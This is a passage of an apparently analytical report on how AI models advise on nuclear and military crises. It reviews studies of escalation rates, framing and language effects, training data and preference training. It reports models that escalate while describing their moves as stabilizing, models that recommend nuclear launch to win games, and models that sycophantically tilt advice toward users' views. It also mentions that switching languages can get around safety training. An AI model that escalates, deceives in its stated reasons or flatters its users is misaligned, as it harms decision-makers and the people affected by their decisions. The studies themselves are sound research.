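No model was hawkish on every measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose "no escalation" more often than any other model, in 58 percent of its answers, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent, and refused arms-control cooperation in 69 percent. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it refused arms control more often than five of the other seven models. GLM-4.7 and ERNIE 4.5 both come from Chinese developers, but GLM-4.7 was the most likely to choose a nuclear option and to refuse arms control, while ERNIE 4.5 was the least likely to do either.

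A second check makes the refusals of arms control look less hawkish. The researchers reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option and asked what the model would recommend instead. In arms control, 14 of 24 answers rejected both original options, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. In escalation, only 12 of 64 answers rejected both. Many arms-control refusals in the main test may therefore have been conditional agreement that the original options did not allow. Every arms-control prompt also included a local official's opinion, so the test can't show how much that opinion affected the answers.

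The models often gave inconsistent advice. On 24 percent of escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The figure for DeepSeek-V3.2 was 42 percent, and 78 percent of its nuclear answers came from prompts on which it also gave a non-nuclear answer. Agreement across all five runs is a strict test, however. Even a model with a fairly strong tendency, giving its most common answer 85 percent of the time, would give that answer in all five runs only about 44 percent of the time (0.85 to the fifth power). An official who asks only once could mistake one answer for the model's settled view.

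The country a model advised affected its share of nuclear options more than the added sentences did. Averaged across models, the share was 31 percent for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. Sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike raised the share significantly for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points, and lowered it significantly for none.

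### Tests that found cooperation

CSIS had earlier tested models on foreign policy in general, with 400 scenarios and more than 60,000 question-and-answer pairs. All the models strongly favored cooperation, especially when advising the United States or the United Kingdom, according to CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*. Some still leaned toward escalation in a crisis, and the technical paper, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), identifies Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B as significantly more escalatory than the rest. A model that generally recommends alliances and treaties can still recommend force once a crisis begins, as human advisors do.

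In the earlier of the two CSIS benchmarks, models recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. In the nuclear benchmark, they recommended nuclear options to the United States least of all. These results can both be true because the earlier benchmark covered escalation of any kind. A model might readily advise Washington to use its large conventional forces but rarely advise it to make nuclear threats. The results may also differ because the researchers tested different models in each benchmark.

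Language models can choose increasingly severe actions in a simulated crisis while describing them in cooperative terms. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of graduate students in four exercises, including one on Taiwan and one on Greenland. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 percent of cases in the first round, but in only 16 to 33 percent in the second. Every model chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The students escalated too, but less than Claude and Gemini did. Yet the models stressed stability, coordination and reducing risk in their written reasons, so an official who read only those reasons could miss the escalation.

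### Why the results differ

GPT-5.2's results varied widely by test. Nearly two-thirds of its games in Payne's tournament included nuclear use, but fewer than 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' escalation prompts did. In Touchent's (2026) *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, it recommended a nuclear launch in every English-language run.

Touchent presented the decision whether to launch a nuclear strike as a move in a board game. In the last round, the model advised a country that had already armed its nuclear weapons against an opponent that had none. Launching won the game at once with no risk of retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians, and it said the country's leaders expected to win. GPT-5.2 recommended launching even when its side was far ahead and certain to win anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in 90 percent of runs when its side was losing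 and in none when it was level or ahead. Touchent used a board game partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, so the test leaves out the refusal that an official asking directly might get.

The payoffs in the game seem to affect a model's aggression more than whether it plays a leader or advises one. Payne's models played leaders with personalities, one of them dramatic, ambitious and tolerant of risk, and this could have made the models more aggressive. But several of Touchent's models, which were advisors, chose nuclear attack more often. Both studies rewarded nuclear use with victory, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a recommendation and kept no score.

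Counting games instead of answers can explain a good part of the gap between 2 percent and 95 percent, but not all of it. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two players choosing on each. If each player had a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on every turn, about 48 percent of games would include at least one use.

Many of the scenarios were also extreme. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) notes that the leaders in Payne's simulations often faced a first strike or annihilation, and concludes that the findings can't be extended to the real world. That goes a little too far, since advisors matter most in extreme situations, but a model that escalates when told it is about to be destroyed may give quite different advice in an ordinary dispute. The way a dispute is described also affects how models respond. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*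 (2026) reports that eight models in a simulated crisis over Greenland chose escalatory actions 10.7 percent of the time at first and 28.6 percent of the time after the researchers framed the situation around coercion.

Semafor also points out that Payne did not use the companies' most capable models. Later tests included stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none of these studies covers the newer models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released. The models that governments use may also behave differently, because agencies add their own instructions, documents and tools.

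### What the tests can show about bias

Advice in an invented crisis cannot be judged against later history. Payne's tournament is a partial exception, because every model had to predict its rival's next move and he compared the predictions with what the rival did. On a scale from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2 underestimated its rivals by 43 points on average, Gemini overestimated them by 55, and Claude overestimated them by 6. On this evidence, Gemini had a hawkish bias in its judgment of rivals and GPT-5.2 had a dovish one. GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in most of its games, but because it underestimated its rivals, its escalation did not come from exaggerating the threat. The actions on the scale are unevenly spaced, so a few large surprises can dominate these averages, and the rivals were other models, not governments.

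Judging the advice by what the leader wanted gives odd results. Touchent's models were told that their leaders expected to win, so a model that launched was doing what it was asked. A real president who asks how to win does not mean to win however many civilians die, but no one would write that limit down because any human advisor would know it.

Human players could provide another standard for judging the models, but most of the studies have none. Summaries of Lamparth and colleagues' comparison with experts differ. Jensen and colleagues write that the models "can be" more aggressive than experts, while Payne calls them significantly more aggressive. Even a clear gap would show a bias in the models only if the experts' own advice was sound. The students in Solopova and colleagues' study are an even weaker standard because they were learning how to make such decisions.

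Touchent came closest to running the framing test, by giving the models the same scenarios in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 93 percent of English runs and 17 percent of Japanese ones. Because the facts were the same, at least one of those rates must be unjustified, but the test can't show which. Small changes within one language also had large effects. When its side was already winning, Sonnet recommended launching in 40 percent of English runs, and in 93 percent after Touchent added an instruction to reason in English. GPT-5.2 passed the framing test because it gave nearly the same advice in every language, but that advice was almost always to launch, the most hawkish option.

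Changing the country's name is a different kind of test, because real countries differ in ways that bear on the advice. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. Some models cited China's pledge in their reasons. Jensen and colleagues therefore decline to call the differences in advice between countries a bias.

Forecasts about real events would allow a stricter test. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) had models assess a conflict involving Iran while it was still going on, and found that they did not default to alarm. However, the models first defined a global war as direct military intervention by great powers, then broadened the definition to include worldwide disruption of energy supplies and aviation. Changing the definition partway through makes a forecast as hard to disprove as a statement that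 something "could" happen.

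## Whether strategic writing teaches models to escalate

Language models often escalate in the simulations, but the simulations don't show why. The models may have learned to escalate from what strategists publish, which covers threats, deterrence and victory more fully than concession, defeat and how wars end. A model that continues a crisis the way such writing usually does would tend to escalate. AI advisors would then share the hawkish lean of human strategic writing without anyone intending it.

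### A skewed record

Panda and Reddie (2026), who run and study nuclear wargames, make this argument in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*. They point out that the classic writers on nuclear strategy, such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, wrote about threats, commitment and resolve. Surveys and wargames on nuclear decisions also tend to begin when someone is already considering nuclear use. Much less has been written on how to keep an intense conventional war from turning nuclear, or how to end a nuclear war after a few weapons have been used. They suggest that strategists should write more about tolerating defeat when the alternative is general nuclear war, partly because models will learn from it.

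They also argue that governments' public statements overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Deterrence works only if rivals believe the threats, so published doctrine sounds resolute. Officials and experts question those threats in private, and their doubts probably don't appear in the text that models learn from.

A model trained only on the public record would learn human advisors' advocacy without the deliberation behind it. The official story of the Cuban missile crisis, for example, left out Kennedy's trade of the missiles in Turkey, and NSC-68 was more alarming than the memorandum Nitze had written two months earlier. The archives on both episodes have since opened, so a model can learn from the private record too. The argument is stronger for current policy, where the private record is still closed.

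Panda and Reddie call their account only a "plausible explanation" and say it is not new. They infer the skew from their knowledge of the field and do not measure it. They also do not weigh the strategists against the diplomatic history, journalism and peace campaigners' writing in training text. Robert Jervis, one of the classic strategists they list, warned that states can frighten each other into conflict through misperception. In one game of Payne's tournament, Claude recognized this kind of spiral and de-escalated. In another, it recognized the spiral but escalated anyway because it thought rivals would see backing down as weakness.

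The training text also cannot easily explain why models differ. Developers probably draw on much of the same public writing, yet some models choose nuclear options far more often than others. Payne suspects that preference training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate and that deadlines overcame this reluctance, though he can't prove it from outside OpenAI. Panda and Reddie reverse his hypothesis, summarizing it as a claim that preference training causes escalation. In Payne's version, preference training restrains habits that the model may have learned earlier from text.

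In the simulations in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), the model that escalated most was the only one without preference training, which fits Payne's version. But the researchers had to leave the history of past actions out of that model's prompts for lack of space, so its task was not quite the same as the other models'. They report that their checks on the prompts did not significantly change the results.

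### The goals of the game

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suggest that escalation comes from the goals researchers give the models. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. At first the players set their own agendas and wrote their moves in their own words. They staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players settled the crisis without even a demonstration. Finally, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

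League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. If they ran each three times, a setup that leads to nuclear use in 95 percent of games, as Payne's did, would go three games without it only about once in 8,000 tries (0.05³). At a rate of 30 percent, that would happen about a third of the time (0.7³). A few runs are therefore enough to show that their game did not reproduce Payne's result, but not that their models rarely escalate.

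League and Dawson's game differed from Payne's in two ways, and they do not know which one mattered. Payne's models had goals to pursue, and they chose from a menu of actions that included nuclear attacks. Such a menu might encourage escalation by listing nuclear weapons as an option on every turn.

Goals could also explain the escalation in other studies. Rivera and colleagues gave every nation a description of its aims, and some nations wanted to change the world order, so aims conflicted even in the scenario that began without a crisis. In one of Payne's games, Claude justified pressing its advantage by citing an instruction that "this opportunity may not come again."

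CSIS's *The Coming Storm* describes crisis simulations in which most human participants also felt a natural pull to escalate, although they expected little advantage from it. League and Dawson say that wargames give players a strong bias toward action that real life lacks. Some of the escalation that researchers attribute to models may therefore come from the games.

But a goal doesn't determine the means. Red could have tried to settle the border on its terms by offering money or trade, or by waiting. A model that turned to nuclear weapons must have learned somewhere that they were a way to win. Both explanations can therefore be true, since the goal may have led the model to try to win and strategic writing may have taught it to use nuclear weapons to do so.

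League and Dawson also describe training text overriding the situation in front of a model. In a set of Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model seems to have repeated a famous event instead of reasoning about its position. This would be a serious fault in an advisor, but it shows that a model can memorize history, not that it generally prefers force.

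### Losses in words and in numbers

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested whether models take more risks when they face losses, as people do. He used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Every scenario offered three options with the same average result, such as a certain gain of 0.5, a 50 percent chance of 1, or a 25 percent chance of 2. He framed each scenario once as a possible gain and once as a possible loss. In the geopolitical scenarios, the options were to negotiate, match or escalate.

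| Scenario | Described as | Negotiate | Match | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maritime crisis | Gain | 54.6% | 45.4% | 0% |
| Maritime crisis | Loss | 24.2% | 75.0% | 0.8% |
| Border dispute | Gain | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0% |
| Border dispute | Loss | 25.2% | 74.8% | 0% |
| Trade route | Gain | 82.1% | 17.9% | 0% |
| Trade route | Loss | 88.0% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Border dispute, in French | Gain | 40.0% | 56.7% | 3.3% |
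| Border dispute, in French | Loss | 24.8% | 68.8% | 6.4% |

Describing the maritime crisis and the border dispute as losses moved the models from negotiating to matching, but it had no such effect in the trade dispute. The models almost never chose to escalate, and in English they did so once in 720 usable answers.

The models were much bolder in a sports scenario with the same odds. They chose an all-out attack in 86 percent of answers when their team was trailing near the end of a championship game, but in only 1 percent when the game was tied. When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the choices as bare mathematics, the difference between gains and losses disappeared.

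The models' attitude to risk therefore depended on the wording and the subject, which supports the idea that they absorb habits from human writing. But in geopolitical crises they tended to match the other side's actions rather than take the most extreme option, which counts against the claim that strategic writing makes escalation a model's normal response. The test was mild, however, because escalating offered no better average result than negotiating, and League and Dawson would expect little escalation under those conditions. Matching can also be dangerous over many turns if each side responds a little more strongly than the other did.

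### Reasoning in Japanese

Language models learn from writing in many languages, so a model that reasons in Japanese may rely more on what Japanese authors have written. Touchent tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the board-game scenario where the model's side was already winning.

| Language of the prompt | Language of the reasoning | Runs recommending a launch |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 93% |
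| Japanese | English | 80% |
| English | Japanese | 37% |
| Japanese | Japanese | 7% |

Reasoning in Japanese had a larger effect than reading the prompt in Japanese. The drop from 93 to 37 percent cannot come from a bad translation, because both conditions used the same English prompt.

In the main test of the same scenario, Sonnet raised moral concerns in 80 percent of its Japanese answers and 43 percent of its English ones, though the prompts did not mention them. It launched in one of the 13 English answers that raised moral concerns and in 11 of the 17 that did not. The moral reasons may not have caused the restraint, since the model may have written them because it was already going to hold back.

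Touchent suggests that the Japanese language itself preserves the memory of the atomic bombings. Japanese speakers add the prefix *hibaku* to words for everyday things, such as pianos and streetcars, that the bombs exposed to radiation. Japanese Wikipedia has articles on several of these objects that English Wikipedia lacks. But Touchent could not inspect the companies' training text, and none of the models' output mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki.

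Later training could also explain a difference between languages, because safety training may work unevenly across them. Other researchers have found that switching out of English can get around safety training, which would usually make a model less careful in another language. Sonnet, however, became more careful in Japanese.

The effect was not general. When its side was winning, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended a launch in 13 percent of Japanese runs, 53 percent of English runs, and every French and Portuguese run. When the sides were level, Claude Opus 4.6 never recommended a launch in English but did in 30 percent of Portuguese runs. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs in every language, four of them almost always. For those five, the instruction to win and the promise of a safe victory seem to have outweighed anything they learned from Japanese writing.

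### What a few sentences can change

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* suggests that rewording a crisis can change a model's advice considerably, which should not happen if training text gave the model a fixed tendency to escalate. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games about control of Greenland. All eight escalated more under the coercion framing, but the escalation rate stayed close to the baseline when the prompt instead stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination.

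This result fits both explanations. A prompt about coercion might lead a model to draw on writing about threats, while one about law might lead it to draw on writing about diplomacy. But the prompt about coercion also adds information about the situation. A Danish advisor who learned that the United States might use pressure would have good reason to recommend a firmer response, so more escalation under that prompt is not necessarily a bias.

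For *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, two researchers at the Council on Foreign Relations reran Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack and ran each condition ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
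| A summary of research on escalation, in under 50 words | not given | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh objectives against the risk of unwanted responses | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lowest randomness setting | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation strategies | 2.76 | 57% |

The instruction to think about de-escalation worked much better than the summary of the research. Mistral could describe ways to calm a crisis when asked, so its training text must have contained enough about them. The skew that Panda and Reddie describe may therefore affect which responses a model suggests first more than which ones it has learned.

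Models choose each word partly by chance, and lowering the randomness setting makes them favor the most likely words. In one small model, this cut escalation by about half, which suggests that much of the escalation came from unlikely choices. If strategic writing had made escalation the most typical response, less randomness should have increased it. The result is therefore evidence against a strong version of the training-text explanation, though stronger models might behave differently.

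The researchers conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. But a de-escalation instruction helps only if the user wants to de-escalate. An agency that asks for ways to prevail would give the model a goal closer to Red's. The researchers also did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so the study does not show that the calmer advice was better.

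### Models trained on military documents

Several teams have changed the training text directly by training models further on military writing. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) continued the pre-training of Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on about 107 million tokens, or pieces of text, from public American military publications. The team came from two South Korean universities and the defense contractor Hanwha Systems. Their training text was roughly 300 times as long as the recorded deliberations of Kennedy's ExComm, which Payne puts at 260,000 words.

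The researchers then trained the model on 255,000 questions and answers drawn from doctrine and ten years of official defense news. In the preference stage, they added 19,000 pairs of answers to a larger general set. In each pair, the better answer stayed close to its source, while the worse one had flaws such as vagueness or missing information. This teaches a model to be faithful to doctrine and to government press releases, a kind of public statement that Panda and Reddie say overstates resolve.

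Training on these documents does not necessarily make the model more hawkish. Much of the collection covers procedures, organization and administration, which have little to do with whether to fight. Park and colleagues' benchmark tests knowledge of doctrine and of events in the news, such as the purpose of a deployment, so a high score does not show how readily the model would recommend force.

### The missing experiment

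None of these studies changed what a model had read while keeping everything else the same. League and Dawson propose to test the other explanation first. They would use one version of one model in one scenario, and vary whether the players have an assigned goal and whether they choose from a menu. They think a few hundred runs would be enough. The experiment would show how much these two features of the game matter, but it could not test the effect of the training text, which would be the same in every run.

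Park and colleagues' method produces a new version of the model after each training stage. A researcher could put the original and each later version through the same crisis to see whether military documents changed the model's advice. Any change might still come from the extra training itself rather than the documents' content.

A proper test would start with three identical copies of an open model. Researchers would train one further on writing about deterrence and coercion, another on the same amount of writing about negotiated settlements, concessions and war termination, and the third on ordinary text about unrelated subjects. All three would then go through the same later training and play the same crises, with and without a goal, and with and without a menu. That makes 12 combinations, or 600 games at 50 games each. Because training involves chance, researchers would need to repeat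 it several times for each kind of text.

If the deterrence copy used nuclear weapons in 30 percent of games without a goal and the settlement copy in 5 percent, that would support the training-text explanation. If both copies used them in 5 percent of games without a goal and 70 percent with one, the goal would be the cause. The copies might also behave alike until they have a goal, and then the deterrence copy might escalate much more. In that case, the goal would give it a reason to escalate, and it would have learned how from the training text.

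Researchers could test whether strategic writing teaches models to escalate by training copies of a model further on two collections of text, one about deterrence and the other about peace settlements. The collections should differ only in stance, but they would probably also differ in period, style and the crises they cover, and any of these might affect the advice. Pairing accounts of the same crises, with one stressing threats and the other concessions, could reduce the problem. If the copies gave the same advice, the added text might have been too little to matter beside the model's original training data. Training a model from scratch without strategic writing would be a stronger test, but it would cost far more, and a model small enough to train repeatedly might be too weak to follow a complicated crisis.

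The experiment would measure a hawkish lean but wouldn't show whether that lean was a bias. To test for bias, researchers could also ask each copy to forecast real disputes whose outcomes became known after its training data ended. If the deterrence copy predicted attacks more often than they happened and the settlement copy did not, strategic writing would have taught the deterrence copy to overestimate threats. If both forecast equally well but the deterrence copy recommended more force, it would have learned to be more willing to fight.

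## Officials' approval as a training signal

A model trained on perfectly balanced text could still become hawkish later if the people who judged its answers preferred tough ones. Officials might be such judges, because leaders often gain politically by looking tough and so may favor advice that helps them do it.

### What leaders gain by looking tough

Jeffrey Friedman ran the surveys that found national security officials overconfident. In *The Commander-in-Chief Test* (2023), he argues that voters care about a candidate's foreign policy positions but care more about whether the candidate seems fit to command. They take hawkish positions as a sign of strength, so a candidate can gain by promising a policy that most voters do not want.

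Kennedy's 1960 campaign is one of the cases in Friedman (2022), *Issue-Image Tradeoffs and the Politics of Foreign Policy*. Only 22 percent of Americans then thought the country spent too little on defense, yet Kennedy made a buildup his main foreign policy difference with Richard Nixon. The campaign's papers, which Friedman quotes at length, show that this was deliberate. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist advising Kennedy, wrote that positions on particular issues would not directly affect many votes, and that Kennedy's main aim should be "to enhance his image." The pollster Louis Harris liked the defense issue because it put Kennedy on the attack and left Nixon insisting that all was well.

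Friedman also used American election surveys from 1980 to 2008, with 8,480 respondents. The median voter wanted to keep defense spending constant in every election except 1980. Voters still rated the candidate who seemed likelier to raise it 0.34 points higher on strong leadership, on a four-point scale. The link was weaker once he accounted for party, ideology and voters' own views on spending. A typical difference in the perceived gap between the candidates on defense went with a 0.07-point difference in strength ratings, compared with 0.51 points for a typical difference in party loyalty. More hawkish candidates also won more votes. Friedman attributes 49 percent of that advantage to the fact that they seemed stronger, with a margin of error from 24 percent to well over 100 percent.

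His experiment gives better evidence of causation. In 2021 he showed 1,000 people invented candidates, each with five positions drawn at random from a list covering 26 issues. Candidates with five hawkish positions scored 0.41 points higher on strength than candidates with five dovish ones, although respondents agreed with both about equally. The effect on strength appeared on every issue. For example, candidates who would keep troops in Afghanistan seemed stronger than those who would withdraw them, though respondents did not prefer that policy.

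Part of this result comes from the definition of strength. Friedman asked whether a candidate would vigorously promote American interests and whether they would back down when challenged. A promise to keep troops in place largely answers the second question.

### Tough tone and hawkish content

Friedman's respondents judged candidates, not memos, and a president who has to look tough in public may want something different in private. The papers Kennedy's advisors wrote for him were calm analyses of what voters would think, with little tough talk. Still, a leader who has taken a tough public position will find a memo that supports it useful and one that undermines it awkward. That is a reason to expect some officials to rate hawkish advice higher, but it is an inference that Friedman did not test.

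Officials might also reward the tone of advice more than its content. A memo can recommend withdrawal in hard language, much as President Biden presented leaving Afghanistan as proof that he could make tough decisions. It can also recommend air strikes in the language of stability and risk reduction, which the models in Solopova and colleagues' exercises used when they escalated. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes tone from content. It treats a warm or polite answer as sycophantic only if the user has signaled a view, the answer shifts toward that view, and the shift makes the answer less honest or less careful.

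If officials liked only the tone, training on their ratings might produce a model that sounds tough but recommends the same things as before. But if most of the tough-sounding memos they rate are also hawkish, the training may reward both qualities, because the ratings don't separate them. An agency could test whether officials prefer the tone or the recommendations by having them compare four versions of each memo, hawkish and dovish, each in tough and in calm language.

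### The arithmetic of a slight preference

In preference training, developers often use a second model, called a preference model. It learns from judges' choices between pairs of answers and gives each answer a score called a reward. In the widely used Bradley-Terry version, the gap between two answers' rewards equals the natural logarithm of the odds that judges prefer one to the other. If judges prefer the tougher of two otherwise equal memos 55 percent of the time, the odds are 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and the gap is ln(1.22), or about 0.20. With no preference, the gap would be zero.

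Developers then adjust the language model to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes this step mathematically. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(gap/w), where w is the weight on the penalty. If w is 1, a model that began by writing tough and calm memos equally often ends up writing 55 tough memos for every 45 calm ones, the same split as the judges. If w is 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of exp(0.20/0.1), about 7.4, and the split becomes 88 to 12.

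The result also depends on how often the model wrote tough memos before training. With the same gap and w, a model that wrote them 1 percent of the time would end at only 7 percent. This kind of training makes some of a model's existing answers more common, so it has little effect where the model almost never gives the favored answer.

Strong dislikes count for more than mild preferences when developers average the gaps, so the kind of memo judges choose more often may not be the kind that training makes more common. Suppose a model writes ten kinds of tough memo equally often. Judges prefer nine of them to a calm memo 55 percent of the time, but they prefer the tenth, which is reckless, only 5 percent of the time. Nine of the gaps are 0.20 and the other is −2.94, so the average is −0.11. Very light training would make this model slightly less tough overall. But with w at 0.1, training would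 nearly eliminate the reckless memo and make the other nine more common. An even split between tough and calm memos would become about 87 to 13, yet someone who checked the model only for reckless advice would conclude that training had made it safer.

Real training only approximates this mathematics, since developers have limited data and stop before the ideal point. Shapira and colleagues therefore tested the direction of the effect on factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer. For each question they collected 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available preference models. The agreeing answers earned a higher average reward on 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the language model agreed with the user's mistake more often on those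 questions and less often on the others. The same reasoning covers traits other than agreement, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies it to a different bias among raters.

Shapira and colleagues also suggest correcting this by subtracting a penalty from the reward for the favored kind of answer. In the memo example, a penalty of 0.20 on tough memos would cancel the judges' preference. This remedy suits factual mistakes better than military advice. Agreeing with a false statement is always an error, but a tough memo is sometimes right, and a flat penalty would discourage it even then.

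### Where sycophancy comes from

If judges prefer tough answers, training on their approval would make a model more hawkish with every user. Sycophancy instead shifts a model's answers toward each user's own views, whether hawkish or dovish. Researchers have studied judges' preference for agreement far more than their preference for toughness, and their work shows how much judges' approval changes a model in practice.

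Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of small open models whose developers had released a copy from each training stage. They measured sycophancy in three ways: how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user objected, how often it sided with the user's stated opinion (50 percent would be neutral), and how often it flattered or indulged a user who asked for personal advice.

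| Measure | Model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
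| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Indulges the user | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Before preference training, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase, 11.7 points in OLMo's agreement with users' opinions, came afterward, when its developers trained it on problems with checkable answers.

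These results weaken the idea that officials' ratings would be the main cause of a model's tendency to agree with them. A model that no official has ever rated may still agree with a hawkish official. But officials' approval can also influence a model during supervised fine-tuning, because someone chooses the example answers. If an agency fine-tuned a model on memos that senior officials had signed, the model would learn their tastes from those memos. The three model families received between 7 and 43 times as many examples in fine-tuning as in preference training, and in each family the four datasets most closely associated with sycophancy came from fine-tuning.

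Yang and colleagues also point out that other models wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, and those models had already gone through preference training. Human approval could therefore have shaped the examples indirectly. The study also did not measure hawkishness. A model that already agreed with its users could still learn to favor force from the people who rate its answers.

Human raters favor agreement only weakly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public collections of comparisons between answers. The preferred answer was the more agreeable one more often than the rejected answer was, by 10.6 percentage points in a collection rated by paid crowdworkers, 8.6 points in one rated by visitors to a public website, and 1.5 points in one rated by people in five countries. When the many pairs with equally agreeable answers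 are excluded, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59 percent of the time in the first two collections, so the 55 percent in the memo example is realistic for a slight preference. Much of this preference was justified, though, because the user was often right.

The results depended heavily on who judged the answers. When a user made an unfounded moral claim, the website's visitors favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the people in five countries slightly favored the less agreeable one. Neither group can stand in for officials. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is worst when people rate answers to their own questions, because they will favor answers that match what they already believe. Officials who rated a system during their daily work would be rating answers to their own questions.

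Written instructions to automated judges can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rules for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rules for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers trained a small model under 20 pairs of rules, with one set in each pair emphasizing a quality and the other its opposite. Inappropriate agreement appeared in 39.9 percent of answers under the rules emphasizing the qualities and 36.9 percent under the opposite rules, and the gap was still growing when training stopped. The researchers had picked qualities likely to produce the effect. Among 20 qualities picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. A ministry that graded advice for "resolve" or "decisiveness" might unintentionally reward hawkish answers,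 though nobody has tested those words.

Once a model is in use, the information it has about its user matters more than either of these. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user immediately before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, an older and smaller model. A system that identified the user as a particular general and described his views could have this effect without any training.

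### Whether agreeable advice changes decisions

Sycophantic advice matters less if people make the same choices, or better ones, after reading it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including investing, forecasting stock prices and supporting public policies. Each person said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63 percent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it.

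Yet the conversations drew people away from their initial leanings. Those who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had not used the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82 percent had expected the opposite. Accuracy also improved on questions with a correct answer, so the most likely explanation is that even flattering answers contained facts and objections that people had overlooked. A version instructed to be more sycophantic drew people together less, but it did not push them further apart than having no chatbot. The extra flattery did not increase approval either, since people found that version less useful and less enjoyable.

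The result is reassuring, with limits. A cabinet minister's staff have already raised the obvious objections, so a chatbot's facts may add less and its encouragement count for relatively more. Most of the decisions were also unlike a dispute between two parties. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) comes closer, because its participants discussed their own personal conflicts with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot were less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to a critical one. But the researchers had told the critical chatbot to treat the user as being in the wrong, so the difference could come from its criticism as much as from the other chatbot's flattery. The comparison also can't show what people would have done without a chatbot.

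Advising a superior is harder than advising a stranger, because the superior may have given an instruction based on a mistake. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) gave four models flawed instructions from a business manager. Some models challenged the mistaken assumptions, while others tended to go along with them. An agency could therefore get a more or less compliant advisor by choosing a different model.

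### How ministries choose and adapt models

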